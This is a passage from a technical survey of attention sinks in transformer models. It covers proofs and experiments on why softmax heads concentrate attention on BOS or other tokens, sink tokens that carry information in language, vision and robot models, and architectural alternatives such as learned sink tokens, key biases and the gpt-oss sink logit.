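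Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, tested mixing without removing BOS or otherwise changing the input. For four models, including LLaMA3-8B and Gemma 7B, they calculated what each head would add if it spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see, and measured the average cosine similarity between tokens' vectors.

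In LLaMA3-8B, the heads' value and output matrices made the tokens less alike and the attention weights made them more alike, so similarity rose slightly overall. With attention spread evenly across tokens, it rose much more. Súkeník and colleagues also prove that a suitable value matrix could reverse this effect, but they found few heads in which it did. The LLaMA measurement is better evidence than the Gemma test that sinks slow the rise in similarity, because it keeps the model in its normal state. But it covers one attention step at a time and leaves out the feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't show that a whole model would collapse.

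### Longer texts and larger models

If sinks control mixing, training on longer texts should produce more of them. Barbero and colleagues trained another set of 120-million-parameter models, each on 5 billion tokens, and varied only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks. The sink rate rose with length and then levelled off. All the models reached similar validation losses.

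They then compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and counted the heads that give BOS more than 0.8 of their attention on average, a much stricter threshold than the usual 0.3. They measured this on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Share of heads above 0.8 | Heads not above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% | about 1,360 |
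| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% | about 3,500 |

Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to BOS. However, they measured the share of heads that give BOS at least 80% of their attention, which was 78.29%. This implies that BOS gets at least about 63% of all attention on these texts (0.8 times 78.29%).

Both results agree with the prediction, but neither tests it very specifically. The Llama models differ in width and number of heads as well as in depth. A model with 16 times as many heads may have more heads with a narrow function, like the apostrophe head, which are off most of the time. The larger model also has more heads without a strong sink, about 3,500 compared with 550, so it still mixes information between tokens.

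The work of Súkeník and colleagues suggests another possible explanation for the length result. A head can avoid mixing without a sink if each token attends only to itself, which they call diagonal attention. They compare how large the weights must be for each pattern. In the simplest case, where all the tokens' vectors are at right angles, the required size grows with the square root of the number of tokens for a sink and with the number itself for diagonal attention. For 64 tokens, the ratio is 8 to 64. A sink needs only one rule, "attend to BOS", while diagonal attention requires distinguishing every token from every other.

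Training usually penalises large weights, so it should favour sinks more strongly as texts get longer, even if over-mixing plays no part. The weight-decay results of Gu and colleagues partly support this, but sinks also formed in their small models without any penalty, so the penalty can't be the only reason sinks form.

Graph transformers complicate the over-mixing account. They process networks such as molecules, in which each atom is a token, and their tokens become too similar with depth, as in language models. Yet *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (2026) reports that one such model, GRIT, rarely forms sinks on molecules and forms even fewer when trained on larger graphs. Sinks became far more common when the researchers replaced GRIT's method of scoring pairs of tokens with the usual dot product. So over-mixing doesn't produce sinks unless the model also has a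 scoring method that makes them easy to form.

### A proof that some tasks need a sink

Experiments can show that trained models form sinks, but they can't prove that softmax models need them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for one task, which resembles what the apostrophe head does.

Each sequence starts with BOS and contains one trigger at a random position. Every token's vector has three entries that mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary, followed by at least two content entries. The content is zero for BOS and random for all other tokens. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all non-BOS tokens so far, including the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo scores a model by its largest error at any position in any possible sequence.

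He proves that a small enough error forces a sink in a model with one attention layer and one head. For any level of attention below 100%, such as 99.9%, if the model's largest error is small enough, every token other than the trigger gives BOS at least that much attention in nearly all sequences.

The idea behind the proof is that the head can't make ordinary tokens' values zero, because it needs those values at the trigger. BOS is the only token it can ignore safely. The argument runs by contradiction:

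1. BOS can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value. The correct output there is zero, so that value must be close to zero.
2. Suppose that some token other than the trigger gives an ordinary token a fixed share of its attention, say 10%. The output must still be close to zero. Ran-Milo uses shorter sequences, which contain fewer tokens that could cancel the contribution, to show that the ordinary token's value must then be close to zero too.
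3. If this happens in more than a tiny share of sequences, the value matrix must erase many ordinary tokens. Among them are two that differ clearly in one content entry and are otherwise identical.
4. Put each of these two tokens directly after BOS, followed by the same trigger. The correct averages differ by half the difference between the tokens. The model has erased both tokens, so it can only vary how strongly it adds the trigger's own value. That moves the output along a single line, which can't match the required difference for every content entry.

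For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only the weaker result that at least one token other than BOS and the trigger must attend almost entirely to BOS in at least one layer. This does not explain why most heads in Llama 405B have a sink.

He then replaces the softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. A single ReLU layer solves the task perfectly with no attention to BOS. At the trigger, each token except BOS gets a score of 1, and the model divides by the number of these tokens to get the average. At every other position all the scores are zero, so the output is zero. In training runs with sequences of 16 tokens, softmax models formed strong sinks and ReLU models formed none. Guo and colleagues had found the same difference in their copying task.

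Random content is important to the proof because no fixed value can cancel content that changes at random. In Guo and colleagues' simplified model, BOS doesn't need much attention because its value can cancel what the other tokens add. This works only because they assume every text has the same mix of characters.

The theorem also depends on the restriction to one head per layer. Suppose two heads have opposite value matrices and attend to ordinary tokens in the same way, so that their outputs cancel. At the trigger, one head averages all the tokens except BOS and the other attends to BOS. Together they solve the task without a sink at any ordinary token. Ran-Milo's trained models with several heads still formed sinks, although some individual heads had none, so training seems to favour sinks even where the theorem doesn't require them.

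Súkeník and colleagues object to the proof's assumption that any pair of tokens that can occur later in a sequence can also occur in the second and third positions. The proof needs this because it moves pairs there. Real text doesn't guarantee this, though it looks harmless in the artificial task. They prove a related result without the assumption. If a head must output exactly zero at some tokens and copy earlier tokens at others, it must attend fully to BOS wherever it outputs zero. This result requires other conditions, including a BOS value of exactly zero and restrictions on the directions of the tokens' vectors. The restrictions on directions held in the trained models they checked.

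Both theorems show that a softmax head needs a sink if it has to output zero. Experiments must establish whether heads in language models have this requirement. The apostrophe head suggests that some do, at least approximately.

### What models without sinks lose

Sinks themselves are not essential for good performance. Sigmoid attention nearly removed them in models of up to 1 billion parameters with little or no increase in loss, and models with explicit gates work well with weak sinks. But all these designs give a head another way to output almost nothing. This supports the off-switch account, in which sinks make up for the softmax's lack of a built-in way to do so.

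The same results can't show whether over-mixing matters, because a sigmoid or a gate that silences a head also stops it from mixing tokens. Diagonal attention distinguishes the two accounts better, since it prevents mixing but still adds something to the token's vector. If preventing mixing were all that mattered, diagonal attention would be enough. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B, 6% in GPT-2 medium and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B give at least 40% of their attention to the diagonal. So models sometimes use diagonal attention, but much less often than sinks.

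That preference fits the off-switch explanation, because a specialised head usually needs to add nothing. It also fits a sink's smaller drawbacks. The evidence for the off switch is stronger overall, since it includes heads with identifiable triggers, tests that remove a component, and a proof for a simple task. Reduced mixing is a likely benefit of switching heads off, but it is less clear that sinks form during training for that reason.

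### Where the setting comes from

In both accounts, a sink adjusts the strength of a head's output without changing the relative weights the head gives the other tokens.

The attending token helps determine the sink's weight, because the head computes that weight afresh from each token's query. In the copying task of Guo and colleagues, the head is active when the current character is t, e or a space, and dormant otherwise. The apostrophe head's activity also depends on the neighbouring token. A token's vector in the first layer contains no information about its neighbours, so the head can detect an apostrophe only through the apostrophe's own key.

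Two adjacent tokens can therefore have opposite settings in the same head. The sink's key is the same for both, because BOS can't attend to later tokens.

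## Evidence that some sink tokens carry information

The first token of a text can't hold information about the words that follow it, but a sink at a full stop mid-text can attend to everything before it, and a sink at an image patch in a vision transformer can attend to the whole image. Some of these sinks seem to hold information, though it is harder to show that the model uses it.

### Catch, tag, release

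Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, accept the no-op account for the first token but think it leaves out the sinks that form later in a text. Those sinks vary with the text, and punctuation marks are common examples. If heads needed only an off switch, one sink would be enough. Zhang, Khan and Papyan propose that the later ones label groups of tokens, in three steps:

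1. Catch: in one head, a sink draws most of the attention of a group of later tokens.
2. Tag: the head adds the sink's value to each of these tokens, which shifts them all in the same direction.
3. Release: the tokens move on to later layers with this shift, or tag, still in their vectors, and a later head can use it to pick them out.

In the equation for a head's output, the tag is the term a·v, so both a and v must be large.

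The main evidence comes from Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium language model. In one head of layer 3, later tokens attended to two sinks. Zhang, Khan and Papyan reduced the head's outputs to the two or three directions in which they varied most, and found that the tokens fell into groups according to the sink they attended to. Nearly the same groups appeared in the tokens' vectors in layer 17.

The grouping in layer 17 could arise without tags. If two sinks divide a text into stretches, the tokens in each stretch are close together and probably about the same thing, so their vectors might be similar anyway. The grouping also doesn't show that a later layer uses the tags.

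A later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks* (NeurIPS 2025), adds experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. The probes could recover information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. This is better evidence that tags hold information than the groups are, but it can't show that the model itself uses that information. The later version also reports the mechanism in reasoning models, where it involves more heads.

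*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* gives another reason not to treat all sinks alike. It reports sinks across 11 model families that form mainly in middle layers, last for a varying number of layers and receive less attention than the BOS token.

### Averaging with a tag

Zhang, Khan and Papyan also built a small task that a model can solve using tags. The input is a list of numbers containing a separator, and the model must output the average of the numbers after the separator. Their model has two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks.

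Each number x is embedded as the pair (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), where s is large. In the first layer, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their pairs, which is xy + 1 for two numbers x and y, and s for a number and the separator. Every number after the separator therefore gives it nearly all its attention, while the numbers before it cannot attend to it. The value matrix sets the first entry of each pair to zero and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator's value is (0, s) and a number's value is (0, 1).

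Take the list 1, 3, separator, 2, 4, with s = 30. After the first layer has added its output, the five tokens are approximately

(1, 0), (3, 0), (0, 0), (2, 29), (4, 29)

The second entry is now a tag that marks the numbers after the separator. In the simplest version of the second layer, the score is the product of two tokens' second entries. The last token scores 29 × 29 = 841 with the tagged tokens and 0 with the others, so it divides its attention almost equally between 2 and 4. It averages their first entries and outputs 3.

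The theorem states that the output approaches the exact average as s grows, whatever the numbers. It describes one set of weights that works and doesn't rule out others, so it doesn't prove the claim in the first version's abstract that tasks like averaging make the mechanism necessary. The NeurIPS abstract claims only that the mechanism can solve a minimal problem and emerges when a model trains on that problem.

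A softmax head can evidently use a sink either to turn itself off or to pass information to the next layer. In Ran-Milo's averaging task, the sink turned the head off, so its value had to be close to zero. In the task with the separator, the sink's value has to be large because the next layer uses it to determine which numbers to include.

### Removing the tags by pruning

To test whether the mechanism matters in a real model, Zhang, Khan and Papyan used pruning, which shrinks a model by setting many of its weights to zero. In their averaging model, the sink and the tag depend on low-rank matrices, which map every input onto a few directions. Ordinary pruning doesn't specifically protect low-rank structure. OATS, an earlier compression method by Zhang and Papyan, protects it by splitting each weight matrix into a part with many zeros and a low-rank part.

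In a copy of Phi-3 Medium compressed by half with the OATS method, deleting the low-rank parts of the attention matrices in layer 2 removed the sinks in the head examined. Two ordinary pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, removed a sink in layer 36 that OATS kept.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan then measured scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, the three compressed models scored about the same. With more examples, the OATS model outscored the other two by a growing margin, and the SparseGPT model did not improve. The researchers argue that a model needs tags to keep the examples apart.

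This evidence is indirect, because the methods change weights throughout the model, and OATS may preserve much more than sinks. Erasing only the tag from the caught tokens' vectors would be a more specific test.

### Registers in vision transformers

The idea that sinks store information appeared earlier in research on images. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a token, and many add a CLS token whose final vector represents the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues described patches whose vectors become far longer than the rest and receive much of the CLS token's attention. These patches tend to lie in plain background. Their vectors lose information about the patch's own pixels and position and hold information about the whole image instead.

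Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches as memory, much as a processor uses registers. They therefore trained models with extra "register" tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. This removed the extremely long patch vectors whether the models were trained with class labels (DeiT-III), text (OpenCLIP) or images alone (DINOv2). Patches could then describe their own part of the image, which helped with tasks such as segmentation, where a model labels each region.

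Registers don't have to be trained, however. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long vectors in one OpenCLIP model to a feed-forward block in layer 6. Fewer than ten of the block's neurons were consistently very active on the affected patches. For each of these neurons, they copied its highest activation to a position they chose and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector then appeared at that position, and the CLS token's attention shifted there too.

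They next added an untrained register, an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros, and moved the activations there. On ImageNet classification, DINOv2 scored 86.3% with or without this register, and the version with trained registers scored 86.7%. Its segmentation score rose from 48.2 to 49.1 with either kind of register.

To see what the tokens contain, Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the final vector of a single token. Its accuracy in per cent on three sets of images was:

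| Token | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 85.6 | 99.4 | 93.4 |
| Patch at the centre of the image | 73.3 | 98.0 | 88.1 |
| Patch with a very long vector | 84.5 | 99.2 | 92.8 |
| Trained register | 83.1 | 99.2 | 93.0 |
| Untrained register | 84.5 | 99.1 | 93.0 |

Some sink tokens contain information about the image. The untrained register starts out empty, so any information the classifier gets from it must have come from the image while the model was running. The classifier also predicts the image's class far more accurately from a background patch with a long vector than from the patch at the image's centre.

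The model may not need that information, though. When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero everywhere instead of moving their activations, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%. But they report that a bias in the attention layers can replace the long vectors. If this bias is the same for every image, it can't carry information about any particular image. Accuracy may therefore have fallen mostly because the model lost a place to send attention, with the stored information as a by-product.

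### The dispute over visual sinks

Vision-language models pass an image through a vision transformer and give the resulting tokens to a language model along with the text. A few of these image tokens become visual sinks, which draw much of the attention on the image regardless of the question. In *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025), Luo and colleagues conclude that the sinks from the vision transformer encode important high-level information about the image. They propose two ways to use this information, a repositioning method that needs no training and a trained framework called DIYSink, and report that both work on a range of benchmarks.

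Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found that most of the visual sinks they studied could be removed with little effect. They tested ten models on V*, a set of questions about small details in images, with a box around the object in question. They counted an image token as a visual sink if it received at least 100 times an even share of the attention on the image and lay outside the box. In seven of the models, visual sinks received 24% to 81% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest.

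The language model strongly influences whether visual sinks form. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision transformer but have different language models, and sinks received 2% of the attention on the image in one and 24% in the other.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues also found that an image token becomes a sink because its key points in nearly the same direction as the key of the language model's text sink, a token usually near the start of the prompt. When they removed this direction from the visual sinks' keys in four models, the sinks' share of the attention on the image dropped to zero. When they gave the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens drew 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. With a random key of the same length, they drew at most 9%.

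They then edited the keys in every layer so that visual sinks no longer stood out in this direction, and left the queries and values alone. The four models with visual sinks and ordinary full attention responded as follows:

| Model | Question's attention on the text sink | Images in which the most-attended image token is on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 0% → 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 0% → 41% |
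| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 0% → 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 0% → 16% |

Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The object ranked first only because the sinks no longer outranked it, not because it gained attention. Earlier researchers had regarded attention on visual sinks as misplaced and redirected it to the rest of the image. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues did this, attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same.

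The equation for a head's output explains why so little changes. The visual sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, because their value vectors are short. The attention they lose goes to the text sink, whose value vector should also be short. The total weight on sinks hardly changes, so the head scales down the other tokens by about the same factor as before.

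Google's Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, which is too short for the question to reach the text sink. A few image tokens act as sinks in these layers instead, but their value vectors have ordinary length and dominate the layers' output. Editing the keys changed Gemma-4's predictions much more than the other models', so Gemma-4 uses what these tokens supply, though that could be a fixed vector that contains no information about the image.

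These results show that in most of these models a visual sink's share of attention greatly overstates its influence on the answer. They don't refute Luo and colleagues, who studied sinks that form in the vision transformer. Zhang, Martin and colleagues selected tokens by the attention they receive in the language model, and the two groups of tokens may overlap only partly. The key edit also leaves the values in place, so a head could still read a former sink. And V* questions concern small details, for which high-level information about the image may be of little use.

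This matters to anyone who uses attention maps to find which parts of an image a model attended to. In one application, a program crops the region with the most attention and feeds the crop back to the model. With Qwen3-VL-8B on the V* benchmark, crops from the unedited map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% after the edit.

### Heavily attended tokens in a robot policy

Robot policies show the opposite mismatch, in which tokens that researchers have called sinks have ordinary values. The model π0.5 takes camera images and an instruction and plans 50 robot actions at once, each represented by a token. The robot carries out the first five, then the model plans again. Wang and colleagues noticed that the first and last action tokens receive extra attention and named them radial action sinks.

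In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used one version of π0.5 on five simulated kitchen tasks to check whether these two tokens behave like the sinks of language models. Together they receive 5.4% of the attention among the actions, not much more than the 4% they would receive if it were spread evenly. The excess comes from RoPE, and at most noise levels it disappears when the rotations responsible are removed. The tokens' value vectors are 2% to 3% longer than the average action token's, and they contribute about 1.5 times as much to the attention output as an average action token.

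Zheng and colleagues then edited pairs of tokens in every layer and ran 250 episodes under each condition. The unedited policy succeeded in 113 episodes (45.2%).

| Edit | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Hide the first and last action tokens from attention | +3.2 |
| Set their values to zero | +2.8 |
| Give their values the direction they have in another scene | −3.6 |
| Do the same to the third and fourth action tokens | −28.4 |

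Replacing the values of the first and last tokens with those from two other scenes lowered success by 7.2 and 3.2 points. Overall success therefore barely depends on these tokens, even though they have ordinary values and make a large contribution. The contrast with the third and fourth tokens is less clear than it looks, because the robot carries out the third and fourth actions but never the fiftieth. The average change is small, but changes on individual tasks ranged from −18 to +14 points.

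The BOS token at the start of π0.5's input is much closer to an ordinary sink. In 12 of 18 layers it gets more attention than all the image tokens together and more than all the words together. In layer 1 its value vector has a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for words. Replacing this value with the BOS value from another scene hardly changed the planned actions. Setting it to zero changed them about 80 times as much, so the policy depends on the value even though it is nearly the same in every scene.

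Zeroing the BOS value also raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 points in one run and 6.0 in another. Zheng and colleagues can't explain the improvement and claim it only for this version of the model. They also checked whether BOS keeps the action tokens from becoming too similar, as one might expect from the over-mixing account. Hiding BOS left the spread of the 50 actions at 98.7% of normal.

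### A test for empty and informative sinks

High attention alone can't settle whether a sink is empty. Zheng and colleagues describe a language-model sink by its high attention, short value and small contribution to the output, and they use edits to find out whether the policy needs a token. Together, these measurements can separate three cases:

| Measurement | Empty sink | Sink that adds a fixed vector | Sink whose content varies with the input |
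|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the value v | Short | Any | Any |
| Contribution a·v, relative to other tokens | Small | Large enough to matter | Large enough to matter |
| Set the value to zero | Little change | Clear change | Clear change |
| Swap in the value from another input | Little change | Little change | Clear change |

The length of a sink's value vector is the easiest property to measure. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* suggests that it is a useful sign of whether the sink carries information. The paper's method, SinkProbe, uses the attention that sinks accumulate to detect false or unsupported statements. Although it computes its scores from attention weights alone, its classifier relies most on sinks with long value vectors. But a short value vector v can still matter when the attention weight a is close to 1, so the contribution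 a·v needs to be measured separately.

The effect of removing a sink also depends on the method. Setting its value to zero removes a·v but leaves the other tokens' attention weights summing to 1 − a, while hiding the token removes a·v and makes the other weights sum to 1. In π0.5, zeroing the BOS value changed the planned actions more than six times as much as hiding the token did. An experiment that only hides a sink therefore can't show whether the model needed its value or its share of the attention. A lack of change is also weak evidence if the benchmark doesn't require the information the sink might hold.

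By these measurements, the BOS token in π0.5 adds a fixed vector. Gemma-4's visual sinks aren't empty, but only swapping them between images could show whether their content depends on the image.

Even a fixed vector can convey information if only some tokens receive it. In the averaging task, the separator has the same value vector in every list, so swapping in the one from another list would change nothing. But this vector marks the numbers that come after the separator, so setting it to zero would make the model in the example output about 0 instead of 3.

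## Building the sink into the model

A transformer with an ordinary softmax has to turn a real token into a sink. Training must give that token a key that attracts queries and a value close to zero, often through massive activations. Designers can build in part of the sink from the start by adding a token to the input, or a key or a single number to each head. They can also multiply each head's output by a separate factor, which removes most of the need for a sink.

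### A learned sink token

Xiao and colleagues suspected that Llama-2 needs several first tokens as sinks because its training texts had no consistent first token. To test this, they trained three models of 160 million parameters on the Pile, following the recipe of Pythia-160M with a smaller batch. One model used ordinary attention, and one had an extra trainable token, the learned sink token, in front of every training sample. The remaining model used Miller's modified softmax, which Xiao and colleagues call the zero sink because the added 1 acts like a token whose key and value are zero:

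w(j) = exp(s(j)) / (1 + Σ exp(s(m)))

They ran each model on a book from PG-19 with 1,024 tokens in the cache and varied how many of these were first tokens. For the model with a learned sink token, the first token is the sink token itself. The perplexities were:

| First tokens kept | Ordinary attention | Zero sink | Learned sink token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.87 | 29,214 | 1,235 |
| 1 | 18.49 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
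| 2 | 18.05 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| 4 | 18.05 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The learned sink token is enough alone, since keeping more tokens doesn't lower perplexity further. This supports the idea that a consistent first token concentrates the sink in one place. But the practical gain is small. The ordinary model reaches a perplexity of 18.05 when it keeps its first two tokens, so the learned token saves one slot in a cache of 1,024.

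The models differ much more when the cache keeps none of the first tokens. Perplexity rises by about half in the ordinary model and almost 70-fold in the model with a learned sink token. Training with a dedicated sink evidently makes a model depend more on its sink. The attention maps are consistent with this, since the model with a sink token attends to that token in every layer, while the ordinary model attends mostly to nearby tokens in its lower layers and to the first token only in deeper ones.

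The zero sink worked less well. Perplexity fell from 19.90 with one token kept to 18.01 as the cache kept more first tokens. The model therefore still used real tokens as sinks, even though its formula allowed the attention weights to sum to less than 1. It isn't clear whether the one token kept is the zero entry or a real token, but perplexity fell in either case.

The ordinary model and the one with a learned sink token scored about the same on seven benchmarks. The sink token's largest reported gain was one point, from 18.6% to 19.6% on the harder part of ARC, which means little because both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. The results do show that reserving a token for spare attention does no obvious harm in a model this small.

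Adding a second sink token didn't help. A model trained with two had a perplexity of 18.05 when the cache kept both and 25.73 when it kept only one, so it relied on both. In vision transformers, however, several register tokens can be better than one.

A learned sink token is much the same as a BOS token that opens every training sample. Gu and colleagues measured almost the same sink rate in their small models whether they used a learned sink token or fixed an existing token in first position. Xiao and colleagues recommended training future models with a sink token in every sample, and models whose training samples all begin with BOS already meet that recommendation.

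### A key without a value

A learned sink token enters the model as a single vector, and the layers have to turn it into a suitable key and a short value in every head. Gu and colleagues tried a more direct method. They gave each head a trained key k*, called a key bias, and fixed its value at zero. The head's output is then

output = Σ exp(s(j))·v(j) / (exp(q·k*/√d) + Σ exp(s(m)))

where q is the current token's query and d is the number of dimensions in the head. Because its value is zero, the key bias appears only in the denominator.

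They compared it with the learned sink token and two other additions, a trained key with a trained value and a trained vector that each head adds to its output without any extra key:

| Addition to the model | Sink rate on the addition | Sink rate on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Key and value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
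| Key only (key bias) | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

Every addition that includes a key becomes the sink in place of the first token, while adding a value without a key has almost no effect. The key bias can't contribute any content, yet the model predicts as well with it as with a learned sink token. For these models, at least, a sink is useful because it adds a term to the softmax denominator.

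The key bias also prevents massive activations, which the model with a learned sink token still develops at that token. This makes sense if massive activations are mainly a way to produce a constant key, because the bias gives each head one from the start.

The key doesn't have to be very flexible. Key biases still absorbed a lot of attention when only a few of their dimensions were trainable, and sharing one key among the heads did little harm. But when the heads shared both a key and a value, the sink tended to move back to the first token, probably because heads use their value dimensions differently, so training can't easily find one value that is harmless to all of them.

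### When the sink has to carry something

Gu and colleagues then replaced the zero value of the key bias with a fixed vector that training couldn't change. They tried two directions. One, v′, points along a single axis of the head's value space, and the other, v″, has the same entry in every dimension. The sink rates depended strongly on the vector's length:

| Length of the value | v′: key bias | v′: first token | v″: key bias | v″: first token |
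|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% | 69.74% | 2.15% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% | 27.99% | 5.93% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% | 0.00% | 11.21% |

As the designated key's value vector gets longer, the heads stop using that key and the first token becomes a sink again. A head's output is (1 − a)·o + a·v, where a is the attention weight on the designated key, v is that key's value, and o is what the head would output from the text alone. To cut the text's contribution to a tenth, a head must set a to 0.9, which also adds 0.9·v. If v has length 20, the head adds a vector of length 18 when it should add almost nothing. Training can shrink the first token's value, so the model can use that token instead.

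Heads tolerate a value of length 1 quite well, perhaps because the model can learn to remove its effect. Each head has 96 dimensions, and the matrix that processes its output could discard the one direction in which v points. That would be simpler for v′, which occupies a single dimension, than for v″, which is spread over all 96. The sink rates at length 5 fit this explanation, but Gu and colleagues didn't test it.

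These results matter for any token meant to absorb spare attention and also carry content. The weight a controls both how much of the text's contribution the head removes and how much of v it adds, so the head can't stay silent without adding the content or use the content without suppressing the text.

Two separate tokens avoid most of this conflict. Suppose a sink with a value of zero gets weight a, and a content token with value v gets weight c. The output is then

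(1 − a − c)·o + c·v

The head can output almost nothing by raising a alone, so a good sink has a short value and a large weight. A token that adds content can instead have a long value v and a small weight c, which reduces the text's contribution only slightly. For example, if o has length 1, v has length 10, a = 0 and c = 0.1, the output is 0.9·o plus a vector of length 1.

The experiment doesn't rule out sinks that carry useful information, because Gu and colleagues fixed the added values to vectors that were of no use to the model. When the added value was trainable, 72.76% of heads kept their sink on the added key. In the averaging task of Zhang, Khan and Papyan, the separator also draws nearly all of a head's attention and supplies a value with a large norm, but the model needs that value at every token that receives it. The conflict arises when a head sometimes needs to output almost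 nothing and the sink's value is too large to allow it.

The validation loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.73 in all of these runs, so a designer who checked only the loss would not notice that the model had stopped using the designated sink. Massive activations also returned with the longer values, as one would expect if the model had to build another sink.

### The sink logit in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use an even simpler addition, the sink logit. In the formula that Fu and colleagues give, b is the head's sink logit:

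w(j) = exp(s(j)) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s(m)))

With b set to zero, this is the zero sink. Replacing b with q·k*/√d gives the key bias.

Unlike a learned sink token, a sink logit takes up no position in the text or the KV cache, so a program can't evict it by accident. It also has no value vector, so training doesn't have to shrink one. But the logit b is the same for every token in every text, while a learned sink token's score depends on the current token's query. A head with a sink logit can therefore vary its output from token to token only through the scores of the real tokens.

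OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models. The larger has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them per token. The smaller has 24 layers and 20.9 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion per token. Attention accounts for 0.96 billion parameters in the larger model, and one extra number per head adds almost nothing to that.

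Miller proposed changing the softmax to make transformers easier to compress, and gpt-oss is heavily compressed. OpenAI stores the expert weights, which make up over 90% of the parameters, at 4.25 bits each, so that the larger model fits on one 80 GB graphics card. This is weak evidence for Miller's argument because the format applies to trained weights, while massive activations occur in the tokens' vectors. We also can't tell from the model sizes alone what the sink logit contributed.

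A constant sink also becomes less effective as the text gets longer. Suppose all the real tokens have a score of 0. With 64 tokens, a sink logit of 6.36 takes 90% of the attention and cuts the head's output to a tenth. With 4,096 tokens, the same logit takes only about 12%, and the head adds 88% of its full output. To keep the output small, the model would have to lower the scores of the real tokens as the text gets longer. A key bias or sink token can have the same problem, but its score can vary with the query.

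The zero sink is even less flexible. To reduce a head's output to a tenth over 1,000 equally irrelevant tokens, the model has to lower each token's score to about −9. This may be why Xiao and colleagues found that their zero-sink model still relied on real first tokens.

A sink logit doesn't always remove the first-token sink either. Fu and colleagues saw no first-token sink when they plotted attention patterns in models with a sink logit, but they report that DeepSeek-V4, which also has a sink logit, still gives its first token substantial attention. In the repeated-token test, gpt-oss kept its first-token sink too. By contrast, the key bias completely removed the first-token sink in the small models of Gu and colleagues. One possible explanation is that heads use the first token to make adjustments for each query, which a constant can't do. The models differ in size, data and much else,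 so the comparison only suggests this explanation.

### A sink with no value is a gate

A sink with a value of zero is a gate that multiplies what the head would otherwise add by 1 − a. The designs differ in what sets this gate. Let S be the combined score of the real tokens, the logarithm of Σ exp(s). If each design's sink absorbs all the spare attention, the gates are:

| Design | Gate on the head's output | What sets it |
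|---|---|---|
| Zero sink | sigmoid(S) | Scores of the real tokens |
| Sink logit | sigmoid(S − b) | Those scores and one constant per head |
| Key bias | sigmoid(S − q·k*/√d) | Those scores and the match between the query and the added key |
| Learned sink token with a value near zero | sigmoid(S − q·k/√d), where k is the sink token's key | Those scores and the match between the query and the sink token's key |
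| Gated attention | sigmoid(x·W) | The current token's vector x and a trained matrix W |

Fu and colleagues use this equivalence to compute attention with a sink logit faster. Standard software for fast attention doesn't accept an extra term in the denominator, and they say existing implementations fall back on slower routines. Their version runs ordinary attention over all the tokens and multiplies the result by sigmoid(S − b), which is mathematically identical to including the extra term. The software already computes S, so the multiplication adds little computation.

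Fu and colleagues also used the gate to measure how much each head contributes. In Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next, a few heads had gates that were open most of the time, while many others were nearly closed. They call this head collapse and consider it a waste of capacity, although a head with a narrow function should be closed most of the time. They added a penalty to the training loss for differences in average gate values between heads in the same layer, which improved scores in all the models they trained from scratch.

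The gates based on a sink open when a real token matches the query well, because the match raises S. The explicit gate in the last row depends only on the current token's vector, so it can close a head even when there is a strong match. But it can't detect a match unless the vector already contains some sign of it.

An explicit gate on the apostrophe head in the first layer of Gemma 7B couldn't detect whether an apostrophe came before the current token, so the head would still need a sink to stay inactive when there was none. In higher layers, a token's vector already includes earlier context, which an explicit gate can use.

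### Gated attention

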